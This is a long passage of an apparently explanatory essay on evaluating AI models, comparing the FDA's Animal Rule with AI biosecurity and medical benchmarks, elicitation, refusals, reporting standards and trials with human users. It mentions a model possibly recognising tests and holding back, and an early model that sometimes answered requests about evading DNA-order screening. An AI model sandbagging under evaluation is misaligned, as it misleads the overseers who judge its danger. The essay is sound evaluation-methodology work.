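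A global mpox outbreak in 2022 let researchers test the drug in people with a related disease. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Ali, Alonga and colleagues, 2025) reports the PALM007 trial, which covered clade I of the virus, the type that usually causes more severe illness. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the STOMP trial, which covered the milder clade II. Both trials randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which.

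| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Democratic Republic of Congo | 49 sites in seven countries |
| Patients | 597 in hospital, 64% of them children | 412 adults, 99% of them men |
| On tecovirimat / on placebo | 295 / 302 | 275 / 137 |
| Healing with tecovirimat | Median of 7 days | 83% healed by day 29 |
| Healing with placebo | Median of 8 days | 84% healed by day 29 |
| Ratio of healing rates (95% confidence interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |

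A ratio above 1 means patients on the drug healed faster. Both intervals include 1, so neither trial found a benefit, though neither rules out a small one. In STOMP, the drug also didn't reduce severe pain or clear the virus sooner.

The safety evidence held up much better than the efficacy evidence. In PALM007, 5.1 percent of patients on tecovirimat (Tpoxx) and 5.0 percent of those on placebo had serious adverse events. But the human dose left 35 percent of the patients with blood concentrations below the minimum effective level, according to CIDRAP's news report *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*. Data from healthy volunteers had poorly predicted how much of the drug would reach the blood of sick people. Low concentrations probably do not explain the negative result, however, because patients with higher concentrations did not heal faster.

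Two more placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit from tecovirimat. The European Union's drug regulator, EMA, had approved the drug for mpox as well as smallpox, but in March 2026 it recommended that doctors stop using it for mpox.

### Why the animal results did not carry over

Survival was the main outcome in the monkey studies, but the human trials had different main outcomes and were too small to show whether tecovirimat prevents deaths from mpox. In PALM007, five patients died in each arm, or 1.7 percent overall. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 2,700 patients per arm to detect a halving of that death rate with 80 percent power at a significance level of 0.05, and PALM007 had about 300 per arm.

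Patients also started treatment later than the monkeys in the animal studies. In one of the studies behind the approval, 83 percent of monkeys survived if treatment began four days after infection and 50 percent if it began after six days, while none survived without it. According to EMA, patients in the trials started treatment on average six to nine days after their first symptoms, which appear some time after infection.

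Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, tested whether the delay could explain the discrepancy. They infected 32 monkeys and randomly divided them into four groups of eight. One group started the drug on day 2, before symptoms; one on day 5, when the rash was beginning; and one on day 9, when the illness was at its peak. The fourth group was untreated. Starting on day 2 largely prevented the rash, starting on day 5 reduced it, and starting on day 9 made little difference. Yet the rash did not heal sooner in any group, even where the drug had clearly worked. Healing time, the main outcome in PALM007, may therefore be a poor measure of an antiviral's effect.

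This explanation is plausible, but it came after the human trials had failed, and SIGA paid for the study and helped design and analyse it. The staff who counted the lesions knew which monkeys had received the drug, though the amount of virus in the blood, which is harder to misjudge, followed the same pattern. PALM007 is a weak test of the explanation in people. Patients who started treatment within seven days of their first symptoms had a healing ratio of 1.16 (0.98 to 1.37), which is not a clear benefit, but many of them may already have been past the period in which the drug helped monkeys. A trial of very early treatment in people would test the explanation better than another monkey study.

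Even if timing is the whole explanation, the animal evidence misled doctors about ordinary use, because people usually seek treatment once they have a rash. The four conditions do not cover timing, but the FDA's guidance lists the trigger for starting treatment among the essential elements of an animal model, so regulators knew that it mattered.

EMA kept the smallpox approval, arguing that smallpox takes a different course from mpox, so the mpox trials may not predict how the drug would perform against smallpox. That argument is a little awkward because the approval rests partly on tests in monkeys with mpox. The best defence is that the infection killed nearly all the untreated monkeys, which made it closer to smallpox in lethality than human mpox is. But Timothy Wilkin, a senior investigator on STOMP, wrote that the PALM007 results add "a note of caution" to approvals under the Animal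 Rule, and that field trials may have to start quickly in an emergency.

The tecovirimat case also doesn't establish whether animal studies are generally good or bad proxies. One drug gives only one point on a plot of proxy effects against outcome effects, and this point is for a different disease from the one for which the FDA approved the drug.

### What would carry over to AI

An equivalent of the Animal Rule for AI would cover research on whether a chatbot helps with biological attacks, but not a medical chatbot, which hospitals can test in an ordinary trial.

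The FDA's demand for more than one species carries over fairly easily to AI evaluation. Evaluators can use several proxies, such as planning exercises on paper and laboratory work with harmless substitutes, and trust the results more if they agree. However, the FDA also requires each species to be likely to respond as humans would. Question sets that share a weakness are more like several animals of one species than several different species.

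Evaluators would find it harder to show that they understand the mechanism. They would need to know which steps untrained people fail at and how a chatbot's advice gets them past those steps. They can study parts of this with harmless tasks. But attackers can change their plans when a step proves too difficult, whereas an infection takes a fairly regular course.

The endpoint condition applies only partly to AI evaluation. Studies in monkeys can measure survival, the same kind of outcome as in patients, but no harmless task has the same kind of outcome as an attack. Evaluators can still choose the closer measure, such as whether people complete a laboratory procedure rather than how well they answer questions about it.

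In AI testing, the equivalent of a drug's dose is the help a user gets from the model, which depends on hours of access, the tools attached to the model and whether its safeguards are on. Nothing corresponds to blood concentration. Evaluators can count hours and questions, but an hour with the model helps a skilled user more than it helps a beginner, and an attacker might spend months on a project that a study limits to weeks.

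A drug also stays the same after approval, and the FDA evaluates even modest changes separately. It approved pyridostigmine, which protects against soman, as a tablet in 2003 and again as an extended-release tablet in 2024. AI models change every few months, too often for each change to be evaluated this way.

The FDA has partly solved this problem for its tests, though not for its drugs. It can qualify an animal model of a disease, which many companies may then use for different products. It qualified the first one in October 2021, 19 years after the rule. Even with a qualified animal model, McDermott says, each company should establish that it suits its own product. Experts could likewise approve the design of a laboratory study once, and evaluators could repeat the study with each new AI model. They would still have to check that the design suited that AI model. For example, a study in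 which people can only type questions would underestimate the help they could get from an AI model that can watch them through a camera as they work.

The greatest danger in applying the rule to AI misuse is that it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The FDA uses the rule to establish a drug's benefit, and does not approve the drug if the evidence falls short. If evaluators called an AI model dangerous only after well-controlled studies with two good proxies had shown that it gave dangerous help, every gap in the evidence would favour release. The conditions make more sense as requirements for showing that a model gives no dangerous help.

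Researchers treated the monkeys early and made sure they got every dose, which made tecovirimat look better than it proved to be in patients. In misuse testing, however, similarly favourable conditions make a reassuring result more credible, as thorough elicitation does.

Evaluators could adopt, with little change, the duties that drugmakers have after approval. SIGA had to plan a study of a disease that nobody has, and AI developers could decide now which usage records they would preserve for investigators after a suspected attack. Following the example of the patient leaflet, they could also state beside any safety claim that it rests on proxies that nobody has checked against real misuse.

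Under the Animal Rule, the FDA also requires animal studies. Methods that do not use animals may support an application but cannot replace those studies. AI evaluators, by contrast, often have to rely on the evidence that is easiest to collect, a model's answers to questions with no human user involved.

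## Tests of the model alone: question sets and simulations

The oldest medical tests of language models use questions from doctors' licensing exams. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a few possible answers. A computer compares the model's choices with the answer key, and the score is the percentage it gets right. Evaluators call these tests saturated because leading models now score above 90 percent, which is too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

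Unlike a real case, an exam question contains every fact the model needs and lists the right answer among its options. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in which models did well on licensing exams, but their performance fell by up to 15 percent when they had to diagnose patients from real hospital data.

### Marking free-text answers

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how a model replies to someone who asks about their health in their own words. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria weighted by importance, with negative points for harmful content. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*). A second language model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided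 by the maximum possible.

Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour, and a rubric for scoring the reply gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for plain language, and takes off 8 for advising him to wait until morning. A reply that only tells him, in plain language, to call an ambulance earns 13 of 18 points, or 72 percent. A reply that asks about other symptoms in plain language but advises him to wait until morning earns 5 + 3 − 8 = 0.

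An average score that doesn't weight criteria by importance can hide the errors that matter most. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five deliberately hard scenarios. Models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of those essential for safety. More than half of the essential criteria were not met by any model.

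The marking needs checking too. Evaluators often report that a language model's marks correlate with doctors' marks, but a model that gave every answer ten points more than the doctors did would correlate perfectly with them and never give the same mark. Setup errors can also distort scores. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report for that model, on 3 September and corrected the HealthBench scores 19 days later because the test had been misconfigured.

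### Fresh case reports

Developers train models on text from the web, where exam questions and their answers are widely available. A model may therefore have encountered the answers in training, a problem evaluators call leakage or contamination. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by building its test from case reports that doctors published in the first half of 2025.

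The test draws its reports evenly from 72 groups of diseases. OpenAI's model o3 turned each report into three to six questions, with ten possible answers each, that follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care. One copy of o3 wrote the questions and another criticised them until they passed. Then 239 physicians checked the questions, at a cost of about $42,000. The test has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions, many of which require the model to read a scan or a table.

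A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly. The best of 26 models did so in 35.7 percent of cases. Chief physicians did best, attending physicians came next, and both groups beat most of the models. Cases have 4.7 questions on average, so a model can score low on whole cases while answering most questions correctly. If it had an independent 80 percent chance on each question, it would complete only about 35 percent of the cases.

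Wang and colleagues also compared results on older and newer cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 45.0 percent of the cases from before the end of its training data and nearly ten percentage points fewer of the later ones. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could new medical knowledge missing from its training data, and the comparison can't separate the two. Any protection against leakage is also temporary. Models released in late 2026 may well have been trained on case reports from early 2025, so Wang and colleagues plan to update the test twice a year.

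Doctors mostly write case reports about unusual patients, so a LiveClin score is a poor guide to how a model handles common complaints such as a sore throat. o3 generated the questions and was also tested on them, which may have raised or lowered its score.

### Virology and laboratory skills

In biology, evaluators mostly want to know how much a model could help someone who lacks expertise. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model solves problems in virology experiments. eWeek reports that its 322 questions combine text and images and cover tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rarely write down. A typical question describes an experiment that needs troubleshooting and asks which of several factors matter.

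The developers also gave the questions to expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. In 2025 o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered, according to the developers' announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

Scores have kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a few organisations in June 2026, scored about 54 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, scored about 61 percent on both the original test and a version that is harder to solve by shortcuts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Models could still score much higher on VCT, but its results can no longer support the claim that a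 model knows too little virology to be dangerous, because the newest models outscore nearly all virologists.

Other tests cover general laboratory skills. Rodriques (2024) announced *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate research. Most science tests measured knowledge, but these were meant to measure how well a model does the tasks researchers do. AI companies adopted several parts of the set, including one in which the model has to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure. FutureHouse made those questions by inserting errors into published procedures. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure.

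More recent tests use unpublished data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental results. Scientists choose the clearest images for their papers, so tests built on published figures may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests models on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The model gets everything the scientists had at the time and must choose the next experiment. Reilly and colleagues then mark the choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. The laboratory's choice may not have been the only sensible one,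 though, so some "errors" could be reasonable.

| Test | Recent score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions | Above 90% for leading models | Yes |
| LiveClin | 35.7% of whole cases, best model at publication | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 61%, GPT-6.2 Astra; experts 21.6% | No |
| World-Class Biology (rare specialist knowledge) | 68%, GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| LAB-Bench, the parts AI companies use | Above the experts by mid-2025 | Largely |
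| LabBench | 40.8%, GPT-6 Astra | No |

In his talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) called many biology tests "pretty much saturated". He added that VCT measures only single exchanges, in which the model answers once.

### Simulated patients and laboratories

In a simulation, a model has to act over many steps and deal with the results of its earlier ones. Medical schools examine students this way, with actors who play patients from a script. Google's researchers used the same format to test AMIE, a chatbot built to ask patients about their symptoms and suggest a diagnosis. Actors held typed conversations with AMIE and with primary care doctors, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors who read the conversations rated AMIE higher than the primary care doctors on diagnostic accuracy and most other qualities. The actors also rated AMIE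 higher on most of the qualities they judged.

Unlike an exam, this test shows whether a model asks the right questions. The comparison with doctors is less convincing, because few doctors normally diagnose strangers by typing, and those in the study could not do a physical examination. An actor who has learned a script may also describe symptoms more completely than a frightened patient would. Google has since moved to a later stage of testing, trying AMIE with real patients.

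OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a biological risk test by the firm Sequitur Research that takes place in a simulated laboratory. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then check its own results, a task that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without guidance once it had started.

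thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that Sequitur found large improvements while OpenAI's own tests of the same model showed slight declines or little progress. OpenAI had not decided what result would be worrying, so readers can't tell whether the improvement Sequitur found took the model past a dangerous point.

Real experiments also fail in ways nobody foresaw, and a virtual laboratory includes only the accidents its programmers thought of. Sequitur assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. Both limitations probably make the model look more useful to an attacker than it would be, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

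### Missing steps, recognised tests and chosen difficulty

Most question sets test only part of the work involved in a biological attack. Ho and Berg describe two objections from people who doubt that chatbots make such attacks much more likely. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which people learn by doing and written questions can't test. The other is that an attacker needs equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think the first may be overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rate physical skill far above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge is about judgement, which VCT does test. As for equipment, many people already have access to a laboratory.

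Medical tests of AI models often leave out the start of a consultation, when the doctor has little information and should keep several possibilities open. In a 2026 study that Jiang and colleagues describe, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, one stage at a time. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at early reasoning. They tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon, a weakness that a test would miss if it scored only the final diagnosis.

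A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, which thezvi suspects happened in some of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests.

Saturation pushes developers towards harder questions. Reilly and colleagues, for example, reworked any task that a model passed trivially. This is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but the 40.8 percent score then partly reflects how hard they made the tasks. A low score on a new test is therefore weak evidence that models lack an ability. The ranking of the models is more informative, though with 20 tasks and a single run on each, even the best score has a 95 percent interval of 34 to 48 percent.

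### Weak elicitation

Rule-in evidence shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and rule-out evidence shows that it lacks one. A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs rule-out evidence. A low score provides it only if the testers tried thoroughly to elicit the ability.

Thorough elicitation makes a low score more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model could give dangerous help, and that a model that can't do so scores low 95 percent of the time. With thorough elicitation, a model that can give such help scores low only 5 percent of the time, so a low score reduces the probability of danger from 30 percent to about 2 percent. With careless elicitation, the capable model scores low half the time, and a low score reduces the probability only to about 18 percent. The quality of elicitation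 matters less for a high score, which raises the probability to 89 percent after thorough elicitation and 81 percent after careless elicitation.

The LabBench results include a real case of this. When Reilly and colleagues gave the models a one-sentence hint, it became clear that the models already had the knowledge they had failed to use. Evaluators who looked only at the first scores would have underestimated what an informed user could get out of the models.

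Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 30 percent if the testers count refusals as wrong answers and 75 percent if they leave them out. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user gets, and the higher one to what someone might get after defeating the refusals. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions on some tests, yet did better than every other model on the ones they answered. SecureBio now leaves refusals out of its main scores, and OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological safeguards removed.

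Testers sometimes limit elicitation on purpose. For the same model, OpenAI asked two pandemic experts to try to draw out ideas for new biological threats using short, open-ended prompts, as a beginner might. The experts judged the model weak at this, according to the passage Turner quotes. Their verdict gives some reassurance about beginners who ask vague questions, but hardly any about specialists who know what to ask or beginners who spend months learning.

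### Do the scores predict anything?

A test can avoid all these problems and still fail to predict how useful or harmful a model is in practice. In medicine, Alaa and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the same models exam questions and cases drawn from health records. Jiang and colleagues report that a correct exam answer only weakly predicted a correct answer on real cases, and that the models' ranking could change. A hospital that chose the chatbot with the best exam score might therefore pick one that does worse on real cases. The study still tested only the models' answers, because health records show what was wrong with a patient but not what the patient would have done with a chatbot's advice.

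In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks and applied it to 56 benchmarks. The checklist has five stages, from design to long-term maintenance, and one of them covers developers' evidence of content and construct validity. Chen and colleagues cite Alaa and colleagues' results to explain why a good exam score can't count as such evidence.

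Few of the 56 benchmarks did well:

- 49 did nothing about leakage.
- 37 were not diverse or representative enough.
- 31 had no clear audit of the data or review by experts.
- 25 left safety and fairness out of their design.

A language model gave the first marks and three language technology researchers corrected them, so doctors might have judged some criteria differently. The leakage figure is less open to dispute, because nearly nine in ten developers took none of the simple precautions available, such as using only data from after a certain date.

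Raman and colleagues divide the unstated assumptions behind tests of medical AI into two kinds. Task assumptions are about the conversation itself, such as that patients ask complete questions, and developers can test them with records of real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as that patients follow the advice, and testing them requires a study of people.

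They illustrate this with a trial in which members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong in written scenarios. The next section describes the trial itself. Given the complete scenario by researchers, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. Raman and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

| Situation | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written question, complete information | 95% | |
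| Question in the user's own words, single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Question in the user's own words, full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| What the users themselves concluded | 34% | 30 points |

The middle steps relax task assumptions and account for 31 points, about half of the total drop. More realistic test questions could reveal that half before release. The last 30 points come from outcome assumptions, and no test of the model alone would have exposed them. The split is rough, because relaxing the assumptions in another order would change the size of individual steps, and the last figure is whatever the others left unexplained. Raman and colleagues also say that the numbers may not apply to other cases. Still, some of the drop lies outside the conversation, whatever the exact split.

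One practical proposal is a form called a BenchmarkCard, on which a test's developers state who wrote the examples, whether the examples contain all the relevant information, whether the conversation has more than one turn, who makes the final decision and what they measured. A hospital then marks the answers that don't hold on its wards.

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had reported about their biological tests by June 2025. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50 percent at OpenAI and 80 percent at Google DeepMind. The three most common sets were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose questions about hazardous knowledge resemble a textbook quiz. Ho and Berg considered VCT by far the most informative,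 and the other two were largely saturated.

Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on these tests is reassuring, while a high score is ambiguous. High scores don't show that a chatbot lets an amateur make a weapon, because the tests leave out so much of the work, but they remove one reason to think it couldn't. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, after saying it could not clearly rule out the danger. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it is now even harder to rule out the danger using question sets.

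### What cheap tests are good for

Evaluators use benchmarks despite these weaknesses because their scores are easy to compare over time and between companies. Ho and Berg point out that no other kind of test allows this. For example, people can compare VCT scores to see clearly whether this year's models know more virology than last year's, which a laboratory study run once on one model can't show.

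Tests of the model alone are also fast enough to affect a release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the external filters off, an early version refused 2.1 percent of requests on a task about evading the safety checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models had refused every request under the same conditions. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused all of them, and released the model on 17 November. Repeating the test revealed the fault because there were earlier results to compare with, even though nobody knows how closely the task resembles a real attack.

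Question sets are useful for tracking changes and for finding models that need closer study, but their results are misleading when people read them as estimates of harm or benefit. Scores from different companies can be compared only if the companies ran the same test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that OpenAI changed the LAB-Bench questions on faulty procedures from multiple choice to open answers. This made the questions harder and more realistic, but the scores can no longer be compared with those of companies that kept the original format.

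### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Publishing a test in full lets outsiders look for mistakes, but the questions may then end up in training data, and in biology they might also help an attacker. Keeping a test private avoids both problems but requires outsiders to trust the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the biology model of that name scored 63.2 percent on private laboratory data, against 55.8 percent for GPT-5.5. The company argues, reasonably, that private data can't have leaked, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

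Danger explains only some of the secrecy. Ho and Berg found that reports often omitted harmless details, such as how hard the testers had tried to elicit good answers. One of their examples is a study in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, in which people planned an attack on paper. Anthropic put the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, which makes the threshold 125 percent, but Anthropic didn't state whether scores could go above 100. Ho and Berg also note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay.

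STREAM is an attempt to set a minimum for such reports. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote a checklist in six parts:

1. Threat relevance: what danger the test relates to, what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question.
2. Construction and marking: how many questions there are, how the developer scored them, and how well the markers agreed.
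3. Elicitation: the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance.
4. Model performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs.
5. Baseline: how human experts did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison.
6. Interpretation: what the company concludes, what evidence would change its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

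The items on elicitation address rule-out claims most directly. If a report gives only the low score of a model with its safeguards on, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards kept it from answering.

Where a detail would help an attacker, the company may leave it out of the public report. It should give the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This seems the best compromise available, though readers have to trust the independent body, and the body needs enough time and access to do more than read what the company sends. STREAM cites cases in which companies misled the public about safety to justify outside checks, including Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx.

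STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a report can follow it fully and still describe a bad test. The checklist calls for disclosures like OpenAI's statement that it had no threshold for the virtual laboratory, but readers cannot tell from that statement whether the model is dangerous. Outsiders can, however, see that a threshold is missing and press the company to set one.

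## Experiments with people on written scenarios

Testing a model alone leaves out the person who will use it. Researchers can safely include that person by using invented cases. The experiment involves no real patients and nobody builds a weapon, so a wrong answer does no harm.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. Researchers write a set of cases and ask experts for the right answers. They then randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI system or the tools they would ordinarily use, such as a search engine. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in education, patience and other traits that affect the score, so a difference between them comes from the AI system or from chance. The researchers score the volunteers' answers against the experts'. If the answer is a long plan, experts instead grade it without knowing which group its writer was in.

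Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third arm in which the model works through the cases alone. This arm helps to distinguish volunteers who copy out a chatbot's reply from those who get the same score by thinking the case through with its help. It also shows how much of the model's ability reaches the user. Vaccaro and colleagues define a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), where HAI is the score of people with the AI system, H is the score of people without it, and AI is the score of the model alone. S is above 1 only if HAI is higher than both H and AI. In the studies below it is usually under 1, even where the uplift is large.

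### A trial with the British public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested whether chatbots help people judge a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Each scenario included irrelevant details about the person's life, because real patients have to work out which facts matter.

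The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four arms. Three arms used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. People in the control arm could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants did up to two scenarios each, and the researchers collected 600 responses per arm.

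Participants chose a service on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if any condition they named was on the doctors' list. The researchers also asked the models the same two questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
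| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control arm was more likely than the people with chatbots to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users were right, about 47 percent of the control arm were. The control arm was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out first.

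Choosing the right service matters more for safety than naming the condition, because it determines whether a patient reaches a hospital in time. The four arms did about equally well at this, with 43 percent correct overall, and people in every arm tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone averaged only 56.3 percent, so the gap between model and user was about 13 points, compared with about 60 points for naming conditions. Llama 3 on its own was not significantly better than the people using it.

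The scoring rule may also have widened the gap in identifying conditions. Listing more conditions gives more chances of a match, and participants named only 1.33 on average. A model that has to name every relevant condition would probably name more than one.

### Where the information went missing

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information the model needed. A model given the whole scenario almost always named a relevant condition, but it did so in only about two-thirds of its conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant gave more symptoms later.

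Two participants described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but it shows how much a missing detail can matter. A doctor would have asked the first participant whether the headache came on suddenly.

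Doctors learn to ask such questions when taking a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what goes missing before a patient has put the problem into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that only answers what people ask doesn't take this history.

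Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident," but a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy.

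The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with the right answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested two ways to predict such results without recruiting a thousand people. The first was to score the models on 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models nearly always scored higher on these questions than people did on the scenarios with the models' help, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80 percent on the questions matched to a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario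 right.

This is a limited test of exams. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus, ten for the brain bleed), and such noisy scores would hide a moderate relationship. The comparison was also across scenarios rather than models, so it shows that exam scores don't predict which cases people will get wrong. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know whether the model with the better exam score helps people more, and three models are too few to answer that.

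For the second method, the researchers replaced each participant with GPT-4o and told it to play a patient without medical knowledge and consult the chatbot. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, with 60.7 percent naming a relevant condition and 57.3 percent choosing the right service. Their results were also far too uniform, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

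If simulated patients accurately represented real people, then in scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people would also score about ten points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of service, and zero or slightly negative for conditions. The margins of error are wide, but none reaches 0.65. A newer model might imitate patients better, but it would need the same check against real people before anyone relied on it.

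### Do newer models do better?

The three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, though related studies from that year each address part of the question.

*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 US users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of an AI symptom checker and compared the results with clinicians' diagnoses. Participants described their own symptoms instead of following a script. The researchers expected at least one version with instructions to ask follow-up questions to be more accurate than a conversation steered by the user. Asking such questions is a sensible way to get details that users leave out. But all five versions used AI, so the study can show which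 works best but cannot measure uplift over a search engine.

Other studies test newer models on written cases without users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models on 17 cases in which they had to decide how urgently a patient needed care. The five models together scored 63.6 percent in one format and 70.1 percent in another, so measured medical ability depends partly on how the questions are asked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, in which the service recommended a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario included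 relatives or friends who played down the symptoms.

### Early planning exercises in biology

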